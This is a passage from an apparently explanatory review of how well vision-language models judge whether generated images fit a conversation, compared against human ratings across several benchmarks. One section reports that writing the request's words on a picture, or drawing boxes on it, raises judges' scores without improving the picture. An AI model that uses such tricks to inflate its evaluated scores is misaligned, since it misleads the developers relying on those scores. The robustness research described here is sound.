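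The two checklist methods did especially poorly with things that should be absent, because they treat "yes" as the right answer to every question. Ramos and colleagues tested this by using each method to choose the correct caption for a photograph from four options. When the correct caption was negative, such as "a kitchen with no people", DSG chose it 10.7 percent of the time and Soft-TIFA 2.6 percent, both below the 25 percent expected from guessing. VQAScore, which uses a single question about the whole caption, chose it 84.4 percent of the time.

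The puppy card shows how this could go wrong. If the question is "Is there a dog in the picture?", a method that rewards every "yes" will give the puppy card a higher score on it than the right card. Ramos and colleagues' solution is to ask the question twice, once about the image and once about the text alone, and measure how far the answers agree:

agreement = P(yes | text) × P(yes | image) + P(no | text) × P(no | image).

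Suppose the judge, given the conversation, assigns a probability of 0.02 to "yes" and 0.98 to "no" for whether the card should contain a dog. Given the picture on the right card, it assigns 0.05 to "yes" and 0.95 to "no", so the agreement is 0.02 × 0.05 + 0.98 × 0.95, or about 0.93. For the puppy card, it assigns 0.97 to "yes" and 0.03 to "no", and the agreement is about 0.05.

This raised accuracy on the negative captions to 87.0 percent, but those captions state what is missing, whereas in the card conversation the judge has to infer it from a remark about the sister. Automatically written questions can also miss requirements. Ramos and colleagues tell their question writer to avoid style and mood because people can't settle such questions by looking. Their method would therefore have no separate question about flat colours, so a daylight watercolour with lanterns could do well on the checklist.

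VQAScore needs adapting for conversations, since "go back to the first version but keep the lanterns" doesn't describe a picture. The developer could write a description of the right card but, as with a summary written for CLIPScore, the score would not reflect anything it left out. Or the developer could show the judge the whole conversation and ask whether the card suits it. That question is harder than the ones Lin and Ramos and their colleagues tested, which all concerned single captions.

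Suppose the judge's probabilities of "yes" are 0.95 for the right card, 0.40 for the new-garden card, 0.10 for the puppy card and 0.05 for the dusk card. The 0.40 means that the judge gives "no" a higher probability than "yes", not that the card meets 40 percent of the requirements. A developer who averages these probabilities over thousands of conversations could easily mistake them for degrees of fit.

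### Choosing between the procedures

Ramos and colleagues timed several methods on GenAI-Bench with one high-end graphics processor. VQAScore took 0.099 seconds per image, Soft-TIFA 0.362, and DEPICT, their own method, 0.492. For ten thousand images, that is about 17 minutes for VQAScore and 82 minutes for DEPICT. Writing the questions took most of the time in the checklist methods, so scoring several images against the same list takes less time per image. Asking for a written analysis before an overall score would also add time, and any of these methods would take longer on a conversation with several earlier images than on a single caption.

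Computing is a small burden compared with the 167 hours one person would need to rate ten thousand conversations. For a checklist like the one in IMUG-Bench, the larger burden is the human work of writing and checking the requirements.

| Procedure | Main cost | What it hides | Errors it invites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score | One judge call per image, longer with an analysis | Which requirement the image failed | Overlooking an early remark, or comparing with the wrong earlier picture |
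| Relevance threshold | The same as for an overall score | Differences between images on the same side of the threshold | Removing difficult but useful examples |
| Checklist | Writing and checking the requirements | Serious failures, if the developer only reports the average | Leaving out a requirement, or giving one too much weight by splitting it |
| Probability of "yes" | One very short judge call | The reason for the score | Describing the conversation badly, or reading a probability as a degree of fit |

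Procedures can also be combined, as in DEPICT, which averages VQAScore with the score from the agreement-based checklist. The average had a correlation of 0.720 with human ratings on GenAI-Bench, compared with 0.698 for VQAScore alone and 0.671 for the checklist alone. The gain is modest, but the two scores ordered 19 percent of image pairs differently, so some of their errors were different. A similar combination could be more useful for conversations, because a judge given the full history might take the remark about dogs into account even if the person who wrote the checklist forgot it.

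## How far judges agree with people about fit

Agreement between judges and people ranges from barely better than chance to close to the level at which people agree with each other. The lowest figures come from InterMT, one of the few tests in which judges assess whole conversations that include images. Judges have done much better when scoring charts against detailed rules and when comparing systems of very different quality.

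### InterMT's test on conversations

Chen and colleagues released InterMT in 2025. They started from 15,604 opening questions on tasks such as image editing and visual tutorials, and had models play both the user and the assistant. The assistant models could use tools to generate images, edit them or find them on the web, so not every image is generated. The conversations contain 5.33 images on average, and about 42 percent of them have five or more turns.

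Thirty full-time annotators then produced 32,459 sets of preference annotations. They scored single turns and whole conversations, and also chose the better of two. Each turn got scores on four dimensions:

- whether the text and the image agree
- how good the image looks
- whether the turn follows from the earlier ones
- how good the text is

Each conversation got scores on five more:

- whether the assistant kept track of the context
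- whether it did everything the user asked
- whether it took the crucial steps in the right order
- whether text and images agreed throughout
- whether the images kept a consistent style

The scale runs from 0 to 3, with an extra −1 for style when a required image is missing. For agreement between text and images over the conversation, a 0 means the images are unrelated to the text or a necessary image is missing. A 1 means clear mismatches, such as a wrong colour; a 2 means minor deviations; and a 3 means no deviations.

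None of the nine dimensions measures exactly whether an image fits the conversation. Image-text consistency within a turn measures how well the image matches the assistant's words, so the puppy card could get a 3 if the assistant had written "Here is your garden, with a puppy under the table". If the turn has no new image and doesn't need one, the annotators compare the text with the user's image instead. Contextual coherence includes the earlier turns, but it covers the text and the image together.

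The judges were GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o4-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, all current when Chen and colleagues ran the test. Each received the conversation and the annotators' guidelines, and scored it once with reasons and once without. All of them except Gemini 2.0 Flash also chose between pairs. Across the judges and both kinds of prompt, the results for the dimensions closest to fit were:

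| Dimension | Correlation with human scores | Same score as people | Same choice as people between two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image-text consistency within a turn | 0.26 to 0.36 | 39–44% | 50–57% |
| Contextual coherence of a turn | 0.12 to 0.32 | 74–79% | 50–52% |
| Image-text consistency over the conversation | 0.04 to 0.25 | 5–30% | 51–59% |
| Context awareness over the conversation | −0.04 to 0.29 | 63–71% | 51–56% |

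A correlation of 0.3 means that the judge's scores account for only about 9 percent of the variation in the human scores. The pairwise results are no better. Most, across all nine dimensions, are between 50 and 55 percent, and random guessing would get 50 because the test didn't allow ties. The highest was GPT-4.1's 59 percent for image-text consistency over the conversation, which fell to 51 percent when the judge had to give reasons.

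Asking the judges for reasons did not reliably improve their agreement with people. It raised the average correlation on whole conversations for five of the six judges (for GPT-4.1, from 0.122 to 0.191). But the average correlation on single turns rose for three judges and fell for three, and accuracy in choosing between whole conversations fell for four of five. Chen and colleagues observed that when giving reasons, the judges mostly went through the guidelines step by step and didn't actively look for flaws in the response.

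The same kind of model did well on a related task, describing which steps in a conversation mattered and whether the assistant had met the user's original request. The models' descriptions reached 4.38 out of 5 when GPT-4o graded them against human ones. The models could apparently follow a long conversation well enough to write about it, even though they didn't score it as people did.

Chen and colleagues advise against replacing human annotators until there is firm evidence that AI feedback works. That advice is sound for these judges and these general scoring guidelines. If a developer used one of the judges to choose between two versions of an assistant, conversation by conversation, the choices would be little better than chance.

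### Higher agreement in two other tests

Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *OpenING*, tested judges on answers that combine text and images over several steps, such as an illustrated travel guide. People and judges compared answers from ten AI systems and from human writers, two at a time and without knowing which was which. When they had to name a winner even in a near-tie, agreement with people was:

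| Judge | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 49.83% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, a small open VLM | 61.61% |
| GPT-4o | 71.08% |
| IntJudge, trained from Qwen2-VL-7B | 82.42% |

The researchers trained IntJudge on 6,014 pairs of answers that people had compared and 25,982 pairs that they hadn't. In each of the latter, one answer came from a system that had seen a good reference answer, and the researchers labelled that answer the winner. IntJudge agreed with people 80.75 percent of the time on systems whose answers it hadn't seen in training, so it had learned more than the traits of particular systems' answers. If ties count as a separate verdict, its overall agreement was 66.45 percent, compared with 51.93 percent for GPT-4o and 32.60 percent for random choice.

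Training also helped on InterMT, where Chen and colleagues trained small VLMs on their annotations. They report that the resulting judge was 75 percent consistent with human preferences, far above the near-chance results of general-purpose models on pairs. If the human choices had been mostly random, training could not have taken a judge to 75 percent on new conversations. People were therefore responding to something in the conversations that the general-purpose judges missed or weighed differently, though a trained judge may also pick up superficial habits, such as a preference for longer answers.

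The highest agreement comes from data visualisation. In *DV-World* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), AI agents made charts and dashboards, in some tasks after asking a simulated user what was wanted. A VLM then scored the results with rubrics, which list specific criteria with points for each. On 210 tasks with more than 3,000 rubric items, the best judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reached a *weighted kappa* of 0.821 with human scores, compared with 0.903 between humans. Weighted kappa corrects for chance agreement, as ordinary kappa does, but gives partial credit for near misses.

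The judge has to look at real pictures here, but a chart is easier to check than a birthday card. An axis label is either right or wrong, whereas judging a card may require inferring from a remark about someone's sister that the picture shouldn't include dogs.

### Single generated images

Results for single images fall between these extremes. In *Evaluating Compositional Scene Understanding in Multimodal Generative Models*, Fu, Lee and colleagues (2025) had five VLMs rate from 0 to 10 how well pictures made by the image generator DALL-E 3 matched short prompts such as "a tiger chasing a rabbit". The VLMs' ratings correlated with the average human rating at between 0.43 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and 0.56 (Qwen2-VL-72B), with GPT-4o at 0.51. The human ratings correlated with one another at 0.91, and Fu and colleagues concluded that such models can't reliably automate the assessment.

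The gap between 0.56 and 0.91 arises partly because the 0.91 compares groups of people rather than individuals. Fu and colleagues split the participants into two random groups, averaged the ratings within each group and correlated the averages, repeating this 100 times. Averaging cancels out much of what is peculiar to one rater, which raises the correlation. If the ratings came from the 30 participants in the main experiment on these prompts, each group had 15 people. The Spearman–Brown formula, which relates the reliability of an average to that of its parts, then implies a correlation of about 0.40 between two individuals, and about 0.62 between one individual and the average of the others. The best VLM was therefore much worse than a panel of 15 but perhaps only slightly worse than one participant. Ku and colleagues also found a small gap for GPT-4V, which scored 0.49 against 0.50 for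 human raters.

Parthasarathy, Collins and Stephenson (2025), in *What Makes a Good Generated Image?*, compared VLMs with people on pairs of images that different generators had made from the same prompt. More than 40 AI researchers rated the pairs on a five-step scale, once overall and once for each of six attributes. The attributes closest to fit are object adherence, which concerns the objects in the prompt, and composition, which concerns how they are arranged. GPT-4o was the best of the general-purpose judges:

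| Attribute | Pearson correlation with people | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Object adherence | 0.501 | 0.229 |
| Composition | 0.467 | 0.147 |
| Style | 0.337 | 0.110 |
| Overall rating | 0.461 | 0.176 |

The kappas are much lower than DV-World's 0.821, but ordinary kappa gives no credit for near misses. If a person rates one image "much better" and the judge rates it "slightly better", that counts as a complete disagreement. The correlations are a better measure of whether GPT-4o and the raters tended to prefer the same image, and they are moderate.

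Parthasarathy and colleagues also found that the raters' overall preference correlated strongly with every attribute except object adherence, whereas Claude 3.5 Sonnet's correlated strongly with object adherence. A developer who checks a judge only against overall preferences may therefore learn little about how well it detects a missing or unwanted object. For the puppy card, a question about dogs would test this much better than asking which card people prefer.

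### Why the results differ so much

Part of the spread comes from the statistics, since a correlation, a kappa and a percentage of correct choices aren't on the same scale. But the differences between the tests are too large for that to be the whole explanation. Three models served as judges in both InterMT and DV-World:

| Judge | InterMT, within a turn (correlation) | InterMT, over the conversation (correlation) | DV-World (weighted kappa) |
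|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.29 | 0.14 | 0.78 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.26 | 0.04 | 0.79 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.80 |

The InterMT columns show image-text consistency, scored without reasons.

**The detail of the rubric** probably explains much of the difference in how well judges agree with people. InterMT uses the same guidelines for every conversation, with descriptions such as "Mostly coherent, with minor deviations", so a judge has to decide what counts as a deviation and whether it is minor. In DV-World, experts spent about six hours on each rubric and checked it against the output of five models, so that it would accept different valid solutions. IMUG-Bench, which lists requirements for each image request, also found correlations above 0.7 between its judge and people on images from scripted conversations. With general guidelines, one rater could call the puppy a minor deviation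 and another a serious one, while a requirement such as "There are no dogs" leaves much less room for disagreement.

However, none of these studies gave the same judges the same images with both kinds of rubric, so nobody has measured how much the rubric contributes to agreement. A judge that agrees closely with people when given a detailed rubric can apply the listed requirements, but it might not have thought of them itself.

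**A narrow range of quality** lowers correlations even when a judge is no less accurate. Suppose the human score and the judge's score each equal an image's true quality plus an independent error, and both errors have a standard deviation of 1 point. The correlation between the two scores is then

r = V / (V + 1),

where *V* is the variance of true quality. If true quality has a standard deviation of 2 points, *V* is 4 and the correlation is 0.8. If the standard deviation is only half a point, *V* is 0.25 and the correlation is 0.2, although the judge makes errors of exactly the same size.

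The way InterMT was built probably narrowed its range of examples. For each turn, software kept the candidate image with the highest score, weighted 70 percent on visual measures such as sharpness and 30 percent on CLIP similarity to the caption. Models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash then filtered the conversations for consistency with earlier turns. Both models also served as judges, so the filtering had already removed some of the mistakes they would have found easiest to spot.

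The scores for contextual coherence fit this explanation. GPT-4o gave the same score as people 79 percent of the time, but the correlation was only 0.28. This can easily happen when most turns deserve the same score. If people give 80 out of 100 turns a 3, a judge that always gives a 3 will match them on 80 turns without distinguishing good turns from bad. Chen and colleagues suggest that the judges may have been guessing, which is compatible with this explanation.

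GPT-4o matched the human score for image-text consistency over the conversation only 5 percent of the time, while picking one of the four scores at random would have matched 25 percent of the time. A narrow range doesn't explain this result. GPT-4o and the annotators must have used the scale differently, perhaps because they disagreed about when a conversation needed an image.

In OpenING, by contrast, the answers being compared differed widely in quality. When people judged them, the weakest system won 26 percent of the time and the human-made answers won 83 percent. One system, NExT-GPT, left out the images in 44 percent of its answers. A judge needs little sense of fit to prefer an illustrated travel guide to one with no pictures. Such easy comparisons probably raised both IntJudge's and GPT-4o's agreement with people, but they don't explain IntJudge's lead, since both judged the same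 pairs.

Noisy human labels limit how high any judge can score. If two raters correlate at 0.50 and differ only through random error, a judge that always identified the true quality would correlate with one of them at √0.50, or about 0.71. Parthasarathy and colleagues had only one person rate each pair of images, so rater errors lower the judge's score. But when they compared some of their ratings with those of college students, the correlations were between 0.75 and 0.88. If those figures hold for the rest of the data, noise accounts for only a small part of the gap between GPT-4o and people.

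In InterMT, human agreement was between 81 and 86 percent, depending on the dimension. It was higher on the three dimensions for which annotators also wrote out their reasons, reaching 88 percent for crucial steps. These percentages are weak evidence that the labels were precise, because they don't correct for chance, which could account for much of the agreement when the range of scores is narrow.

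**The length of the history** may matter too, but the evidence is mixed. Without reasons, all six InterMT judges had lower average correlations on whole conversations than on single turns, with GPT-4o falling from 0.24 to 0.15. In the pairwise test, however, three of the five judges were slightly more accurate on whole conversations. The questions also differ between the two levels, so even a consistent drop wouldn't show that length was the cause. A better test would be to add irrelevant turns to a conversation, keep the final request and image the same, and check whether the judge's agreement with people falls.

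The judges' age can't be the main explanation, since the three models in the table above did much better on DV-World. There, the newer Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.815, about the same as Gemini 2.5 Flash. More capable models tend to be better judges. In the study by Parthasarathy and colleagues, GPT-4o's overall ratings correlated with people's at 0.46, compared with 0.29 for the smaller GPT-4o mini. But a good rubric or some training on human choices has so far made at least as much difference as a newer model.

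### Tests of newer judges

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have compared a judge released in 2026 with human ratings of how well generated images fit a conversation. The low correlations in InterMT may therefore understate how well current models agree with people, and three recent studies give only indirect evidence.

Hakimov and colleagues come closest to testing whether judges agree with people about fit. In their reconstruction game, one model describes a target picture and another draws it over up to ten turns. The judges, GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Qwen3-VL-30B, compared each result with the target, so they didn't have to work out what the conversation required. They agreed poorly with people and with one another. Asked whether the first or the last picture was closer to the target, GPT-5.2 and Claude chose the same one 62 percent of the time (kappa 0.24).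 Qwen agreed with the other two about as often as expected by chance.

The three did agree fairly well on scores from 0 to 10, with correlations between 0.63 and 0.76, and they ranked the pairs of describing and drawing models in mostly the same order. Choosing between successive versions of one picture is hard because they are often very similar. A judge of conversations must make the same kind of choice when deciding whether an edit improved the picture.

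In *What Comes Next?*, Hyeon, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested systems that continue a children's story with a new illustration, narration and a spoken line. Three judges scored each output from 1 to 10, partly on how well it preserved the story's context, and the researchers averaged the scores. Their human evaluation supported broad comparisons between systems but not fine-grained rankings. The context, made up of the current page and a description of the next one, was much more explicit than most conversations.

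*DailySafe* (2026) tests how safely and helpfully models behave in everyday conversations that include images. Its judge, Claude Opus 5.5, is the newest to have been checked against people. The judge's yes-or-no decisions matched a manual audit of 300 interactions on safety in 89.7 percent of cases, on helpfulness in 88.0 percent, and on both in 87.0 percent. The auditors rechecked the cases where they disagreed with the judge, which may have raised these figures, since rechecking could lead them to adopt the judge's decision but would not reveal mistakes they shared with it. These decisions were about models' safety and helpfulness, not whether an image they generated fit the conversation.

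## Whether the judge uses the picture and the conversation

A valid judge's score changes when a relevant part of the picture or conversation changes, and stays the same when an irrelevant part does. High agreement with people doesn't guarantee this, because a judge can give the same score as a person for a different reason. To find out what a judge relies on, researchers change one thing, keep everything else fixed and have the judge score again.

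### Tests for the card conversation

For the invented birthday card conversation, the tests might look like this:

| Change | What the score should do |
|---|---|
| Swap the right card for the dusk card | Fall |
| Replace the right card with a blank picture | Fall to the minimum |
| Delete the remark about the sister's fear of dogs | Rise for the puppy card |
| Reorder the history so that the watercolour garden comes first | Fall for the right card, because "the first version" now means the watercolour |
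| Save the right card again in another file format | Stay the same |
| Add an earlier exchange about post office opening hours | Stay the same |

The first four rows test *sensitivity* and the last two test *stability*. A judge needs both, because one that gives every card a 3 is perfectly stable but not sensitive at all.

Randomly shuffling the history can put "keep the lanterns" before anyone has mentioned lanterns, and then nobody can say what score the card deserves. The result is clearer if one or two chosen turns are moved so that the conversation still makes sense but a different picture would fit it. The same tests work for speech, with a silent clip in place of the blank picture.

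### Visual changes that raise scores

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) ran stability tests on generated images in *Fooling the LVLM Judges*. They needed pictures that matched their instructions to different degrees, so they had GPT-4o write an instruction, such as one for three flamingos drinking from a watering hole in a meadow. They then changed some details, such as making it four flamingos in a rainforest, and had DALL-E 3 draw the altered version. Human annotators scored how well the picture matched the original instruction, from 1 to 5. The benchmark has 500 sets of instruction, picture and score, with an average human score of 2.57.

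Eight VLMs scored the pictures from 0 to 5 before and after the researchers edited them. The researchers adjusted the brightness or mid-tones, added a black border, drew boxes around objects, or applied a beauty filter to faces. They also wrote the words "Reference Image", a keyword from the instruction, or the whole instruction on the pictures. None of these edits would correct a picture that shows four flamingos instead of three.

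Writing the whole instruction on the picture raised every judge's average score in all five subject areas, which included animals and indoor scenes. The averages over all 500 pictures were:

| Judge | Original picture | With the instruction written on it | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 1.81 | 1.91 | 0.10 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 1.63 | 1.71 | 0.08 |
| GPT-4o | 1.28 | 1.53 | 0.25 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2.40 | 2.67 | 0.27 |
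| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 2.55 | 2.76 | 0.21 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 1.34 | 2.16 | 0.82 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 3.13 | 3.77 | 0.64 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 3.86 | 4.68 | 0.82 |

Other edits had less consistent effects. Boxes around objects raised GPT-4o's average for indoor scenes from 1.14 to 2.05, but lowered LLaVA-OneVision's scores in all four subject areas where the researchers used them. The beauty filter raised the scores of four judges and lowered those of the other four.

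The small rises in score from adjusting brightness and mid-tones are weak evidence of a bias. Hwang and colleagues tried 16 settings for each judge and subject area and reported the one with the most effect. Even if a judge's scores only vary at random, the best of 16 results will usually look like a rise. For GPT-4.1 mini on pictures of people, the most effective "brightening" was a factor of 0.9, which makes a picture slightly darker. The prompt also told the judges to consider quality, so a brighter picture could fairly earn a slightly higher score. Neither objection applies to the effect of boxes on GPT-4o, because one of the researchers drew a single set by hand, which left no best setting to select, and boxes don't improve a picture.

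Changing the prompt hardly helped. The researchers told GPT-4.1 mini to disregard superficial changes, and separately asked it to reason step by step. A black border raised scores by 0.14 points with the standard prompt and by 0.13 with each of the other two. In percentage terms, the border's effect fell from 10.4 percent to 7.4 percent with step-by-step reasoning, but mainly because that prompt raised the scores of the original pictures.

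A difference of a tenth of a point can still decide a close comparison. When GPT-4.1 mini compared the pictures with a second set that DALL-E 3 had made in the same way, the second set won at least as often in four of the five subject areas. After the researchers wrote the instructions on the pictures in the first set, the first set won more often in all four. The same thing could happen by accident when a developer compares two similar assistants. If one tends to print words from the request on its birthday cards, its scores may rise for that reason alone.

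### Missing and mismatched pictures

Lee, Park and Im (2026), in *MM-JudgeBias*, ran both sensitivity and stability tests on 26 judges, most of them released in 2025. The judges rated written answers to questions about images, not generated images. Each gave a score *y* from 1 to 10 to the original material and a score *y*′ after a change. For changes that should lower the score, the measure is

sensitivity = average of max(*y* − *y*′, 0) / (*y* − 1),

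so a judge that goes from 9 to 1 gets 1, and a judge that goes from 9 to 7 gets 0.25. For changes that shouldn't matter, it is

stability = average of 1 − |*y* − *y*′| / max(*y* − 1, 10 − *y*),

so a judge that goes from 9 to 8 gets 0.875. The benchmark has 1,804 examples and nine kinds of change:

| Change | Measure | Average over judges |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the picture with a black one | Sensitivity | 0.287 |
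| Remove the question | Sensitivity | 0.317 |
| Do both | Sensitivity | 0.547 |
| Substitute an unrelated question | Sensitivity | 0.976 |
| Substitute an unrelated picture | Sensitivity | 0.516 |
| Add a detailed caption of the picture to the question | Stability | 0.856 |
| Add an unrelated picture to a text-only task | Stability | 0.905 |
| Alter the picture's appearance but not its meaning | Stability | 0.835 |
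| Write the question or its keywords on the picture | Stability | 0.874 |

Judges almost always detected when an answer didn't match the question, which requires only the text, but they were much worse at detecting when it didn't match the picture. If the picture were black, a judge of average sensitivity would lower a score of 9 only to about 6.7.

The judges differed widely in how sensitive they were to the picture. Gemini 3 Pro had a sensitivity of 0.912 to a black picture and 0.955 to an unrelated one, while GPT-5.1 had sensitivities of 0.192 and 0.296. Yet GPT-5.1 was slightly more stable than Gemini 3 Pro when the researchers added an unnecessary picture to a text-only task (0.961 against 0.947), so a developer who ran only that test would have picked the judge that made less use of the picture.

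A judge shown a black picture arguably has no basis for any score, so Lee and colleagues let three judges answer "N/A". The judges did so for 6.5 to 26.1 percent of examples, but still gave good scores in many other cases that were impossible to judge. On the examples they did score, their average sensitivity to missing material was even lower than before, falling from 0.377 to 0.176 for Qwen3-VL-8B. Telling the judges to inspect the question, picture and answer separately raised Qwen3-VL-8B's overall result from 0.660 to 0.726 and GPT-5 mini's from 0.612 to 0.645.

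Judges still make some use of the picture. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) found that replacing the picture with a blank one made judges worse at telling right answers from wrong ones in 40 of 44 combinations of judge and condition.

A black picture is also a much easier test when the picture is the output being judged. A judge that misses a black rectangle beside a plausible written answer may still detect one in place of a birthday card. Swapping the right card for the dusk card is a harder and more informative test, especially if the assistant's message stays the same. If the judge gives both cards a 5 when the message reads "Here's your original garden with the lanterns", it is probably scoring the message rather than the picture.

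A VLM's overall agreement with people can stay about the same even when many of its individual labels change. Omar, Jabarin and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What the Image Shows*, asked 13 VLMs to label whether a phrase in a sentence, such as "kicked the bucket", was literal or figurative. The instructions told them to ignore any accompanying picture. Adding a picture that matched the phrase's meaning in the sentence changed 20.5 percent of the labels, and adding one that showed the opposite meaning changed 19.4 percent. But agreement with human annotators was 54.4 percent with no picture, 53.7 percent with a matching one and 54.7 percent with an opposite one, because the VLMs gained about as many correct labels as they lost.

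### Judges that see a mistake and still reward it

A judge may overlook a visual mistake because it misreads the picture, or it may read the picture correctly and fail to use what it sees. Park, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*, separated these two failures. They took correct written answers about images and changed only a visual detail, such as a colour or a count, leaving the reasoning plausible. A judge made an error if it failed to prefer the correct answer. The researchers then asked the judge directly about the detail:

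| Judge | Misread the picture | Read it correctly but still misjudged | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 14.0% | 16.4% | 30.5% |
| Flex-Judge-VL-7B | 9.4% | 14.1% | 23.5% |
| Flex-Judge-VL-7B after their training | 6.7% | 7.6% | 14.3% |

More than half of the untrained judges' errors came from cases where the judge could answer the question about the picture, so better image perception alone wouldn't have fixed them. The judges did much better when the altered answer also contained faulty reasoning, because they could then reject it from the text alone.

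To train the judge, Park and colleagues built about 3,000 sets of three answers: a correct one, one with a visual mistake, and one with both a visual mistake and bad reasoning. They rewarded the judge for ranking them in that order. The training removed about two-fifths of Flex-Judge's errors on the visual test. It also raised the correlation between its scores and human scores on Chen and colleagues' *MLLM-as-a-Judge* benchmark from 0.404 to 0.466.

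Training on standard preference data would probably have produced much of that improvement in agreement. In a separate comparison with 10,000 examples per version, standard data raised the correlation from 0.404 to 0.454. The new data raised it to 0.458 with the same kind of reward, and to 0.476 with the reward for ranking all three answers. The improved agreement with people is therefore weak evidence that the new data taught the judge to look more carefully. The fall in visual errors is better evidence, although the test used the same kind of altered answers as the training.

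Closer inspection may also help with edited pictures. In *MJ1* (2026), a prompt that takes the judge through a fixed series of visual checks before it chooses between two outputs raised accuracy by 3.8 percentage points on the image-editing part of a standard benchmark for judges.

### Losing the scene or the dialogue

A judge of fit has to keep track of several pictures as well as a dialogue. Two studies from September 2026 help show whether VLMs find the pictures or the dialogue harder to track, but they mainly tested the models on answering questions rather than judging.

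Teja, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Composition, Not Conversation*, wrote 300 questions about 93 pictures. They could split a question into parts, or split a picture into layers that each showed the background or one object in its original position. The layers together contained the whole picture, so splitting it removed nothing. The percentages of correct answers were:

| What the model received | Average of 11 open models | Gemini 3.7 Flash |
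|---|---|---|
| Whole picture and whole question | 60.4 | 86.2 |
| Question in parts, in one message | 56.3 | 85.8 |
| Question in parts, over several turns | 46.0 | 83.5 |
| Picture in layers, in one message | 41.7 | 85.0 |
| Picture in layers, over several turns | 31.6 | 83.6 |
| Layers over several turns, then the whole picture | 65.9 | 86.0 |

The open models kept track of the dialogue better than the scene. Splitting the picture within one message lowered their scores by 18.7 points, while splitting the question lowered them by 4.1. Spreading either over several turns lowered scores by about 10 more. Gemini 3.7 Flash lost less than 3 points in every case, so this weakness isn't inherent to VLMs. The last row suggests that developers who use weaker judges could show the relevant earlier picture again, whole, next to the one that needs a score.

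Shuffling the parts of the question barely changed accuracy, which was 55.5 percent in random order and 56.3 percent in the original order. That result doesn't carry over to the card conversation, where the meaning of "go back to the first version" depends on the order of the turns. *When History Helps and Hurts* (2026) comes closer to this problem by using matched conversations in which the history either supplies necessary information or interferes with the answer. Like the shuffling experiment, it tests how well models answer questions, not how well they judge.

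In the study by Teja and colleagues, open models received the picture in layers over several turns, and many of their correct answers came before the relevant layer had arrived. Counting only answers given after that layer arrived reduced accuracy from 42.0 to 27.0 percent. The models had therefore guessed more than a third of their correct answers or worked them out from information other than that layer.

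In the other study, *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?*, Lai and Huang (2026) paired 499 pictures of scenes that defy common sense with false sentences that contradicted the pictures by describing what one would normally expect. GPT-5.1 answered 26.3 percent of questions correctly from the picture alone and 7.9 percent when the false sentence was added, even though the prompt included an instruction to give the picture priority.

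The other five models did better with the false sentence than without it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 8.6 to 52.3 percent. The sentence may have helped the models work out what the picture was about, and the two prompts were also worded differently. On a smaller set of 100 pictures, for which GPT-4o instead of Gemini 3 Flash wrote the false sentences, GPT-5.1 reached 68.0 percent. How far text overrides a picture therefore depends heavily on the model and the text.

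Lai and Huang also had the model describe the picture before it saw the sentence, then reconcile the description with the sentence in a second call. GPT-5.1's accuracy rose to 84.2 percent, compared with 63.7 percent when it could see the sentence in both steps. Hiding the sentence in the first step helped five of the six models and hurt Kimi K2.5.

A judge of fit could work the same way, describing the card before it reads the conversation. This would stop the assistant's message from influencing the description. But a judge that hasn't read the conversation may write "a garden with a tree" and leave out that the tree is a willow. Asking the judge specific questions, such as what kind of tree the picture shows, would make such omissions less likely.

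Scoring each turn in a separate call may also be safer. *Contextualized Evaluation of Vision Language Models through Dynamic, Multi-turn Interactions* (2026) found that five older VLMs tended to repeat and extend their earlier claims about a picture when they could see their previous answers. A judge that scores a whole conversation in one chat might do the same with its earlier verdicts.

### The right score for the wrong reason

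Suppose people give the puppy card a 2 because the sister is afraid of dogs, and a judge also gives it a 2. The judge may have made the same connection. It may only have noticed that the first version had no puppy. Or it may have missed the puppy and decided that the lanterns were too small. Three checks can tell these apart:

| Why the judge gave a 2 | Delete the remark about dogs | Paint out the puppy | Ask whether the picture shows a dog |
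|---|---|---|---|
| It connected the puppy with the sister's fear | Score rises | Score rises | "Yes" |
| It noticed that the first version had no puppy | Score stays at 2 | Score rises | "Yes" |
| It missed the puppy and disliked the lanterns | Score stays at 2 | Score stays at 2 | "No" |

A judge that only compares the card with the first version would fail on a new conversation whose first card contains a puppy, because it would have only the remark and no earlier picture to compare the card with.

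The direct question is worth asking even when painting out the puppy seems to show whether the judge uses the picture. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) point out in *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge* that a verdict can respond to an edit only if the judge detects the edit. If the score doesn't change, the judge may not have used the picture, or it may not have detected the edit.

One study tested nine judges of written reasoning about images on two measures. The first was how often a judge's verdict changed after an edit to the picture made a false statement true, minus how often it changed after a harmless re-encoding of the picture. The second was how often the judge scored a correct text above one with a false visual claim, using the original picture. Gemini 3.5 Flash, the best of the nine, averaged 0.70 on the first measure and 0.87 on the second. On one set of 22 examples,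 Llama 3.2 Vision got 0.00 on the first and 1.00 on the second. A developer who ran only the editing test would have concluded that Llama ignored the pictures, although the second score shows that it could use them.

A single card can't show why a judge usually scores as it does, because scores also vary by chance. A developer would need many conversations with a decisive early remark, and a second version of each with the remark removed. If pictures that conflict with the remark get the same average score in both versions, the judge isn't using the remarks, however often its scores match people's. The same approach can expose other hidden reasons for a score, such as a judge's bias toward pictures from its own model.

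## Judging whether generated speech and audio fit a conversation

Whether speech fits a conversation depends on how the assistant says something as well as what it says. Suppose the man from the birthday card conversation asks a voice assistant for a spoken greeting for his sister, with party sounds in the background. The greeting could have the right words but still not fit because the voice sounds bored or changes halfway through, or because a dog barks among the party sounds. The assistant's own replies have to fit too. If the man sighs "Fine, use that one" and the assistant brightly replies "Great choice!", the words are a suitable response, but the tone is too cheerful for his mood. The assistant can also reply too early, such as when he is still trying to remember his sister's nickname.

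### Reading the words or hearing the recording

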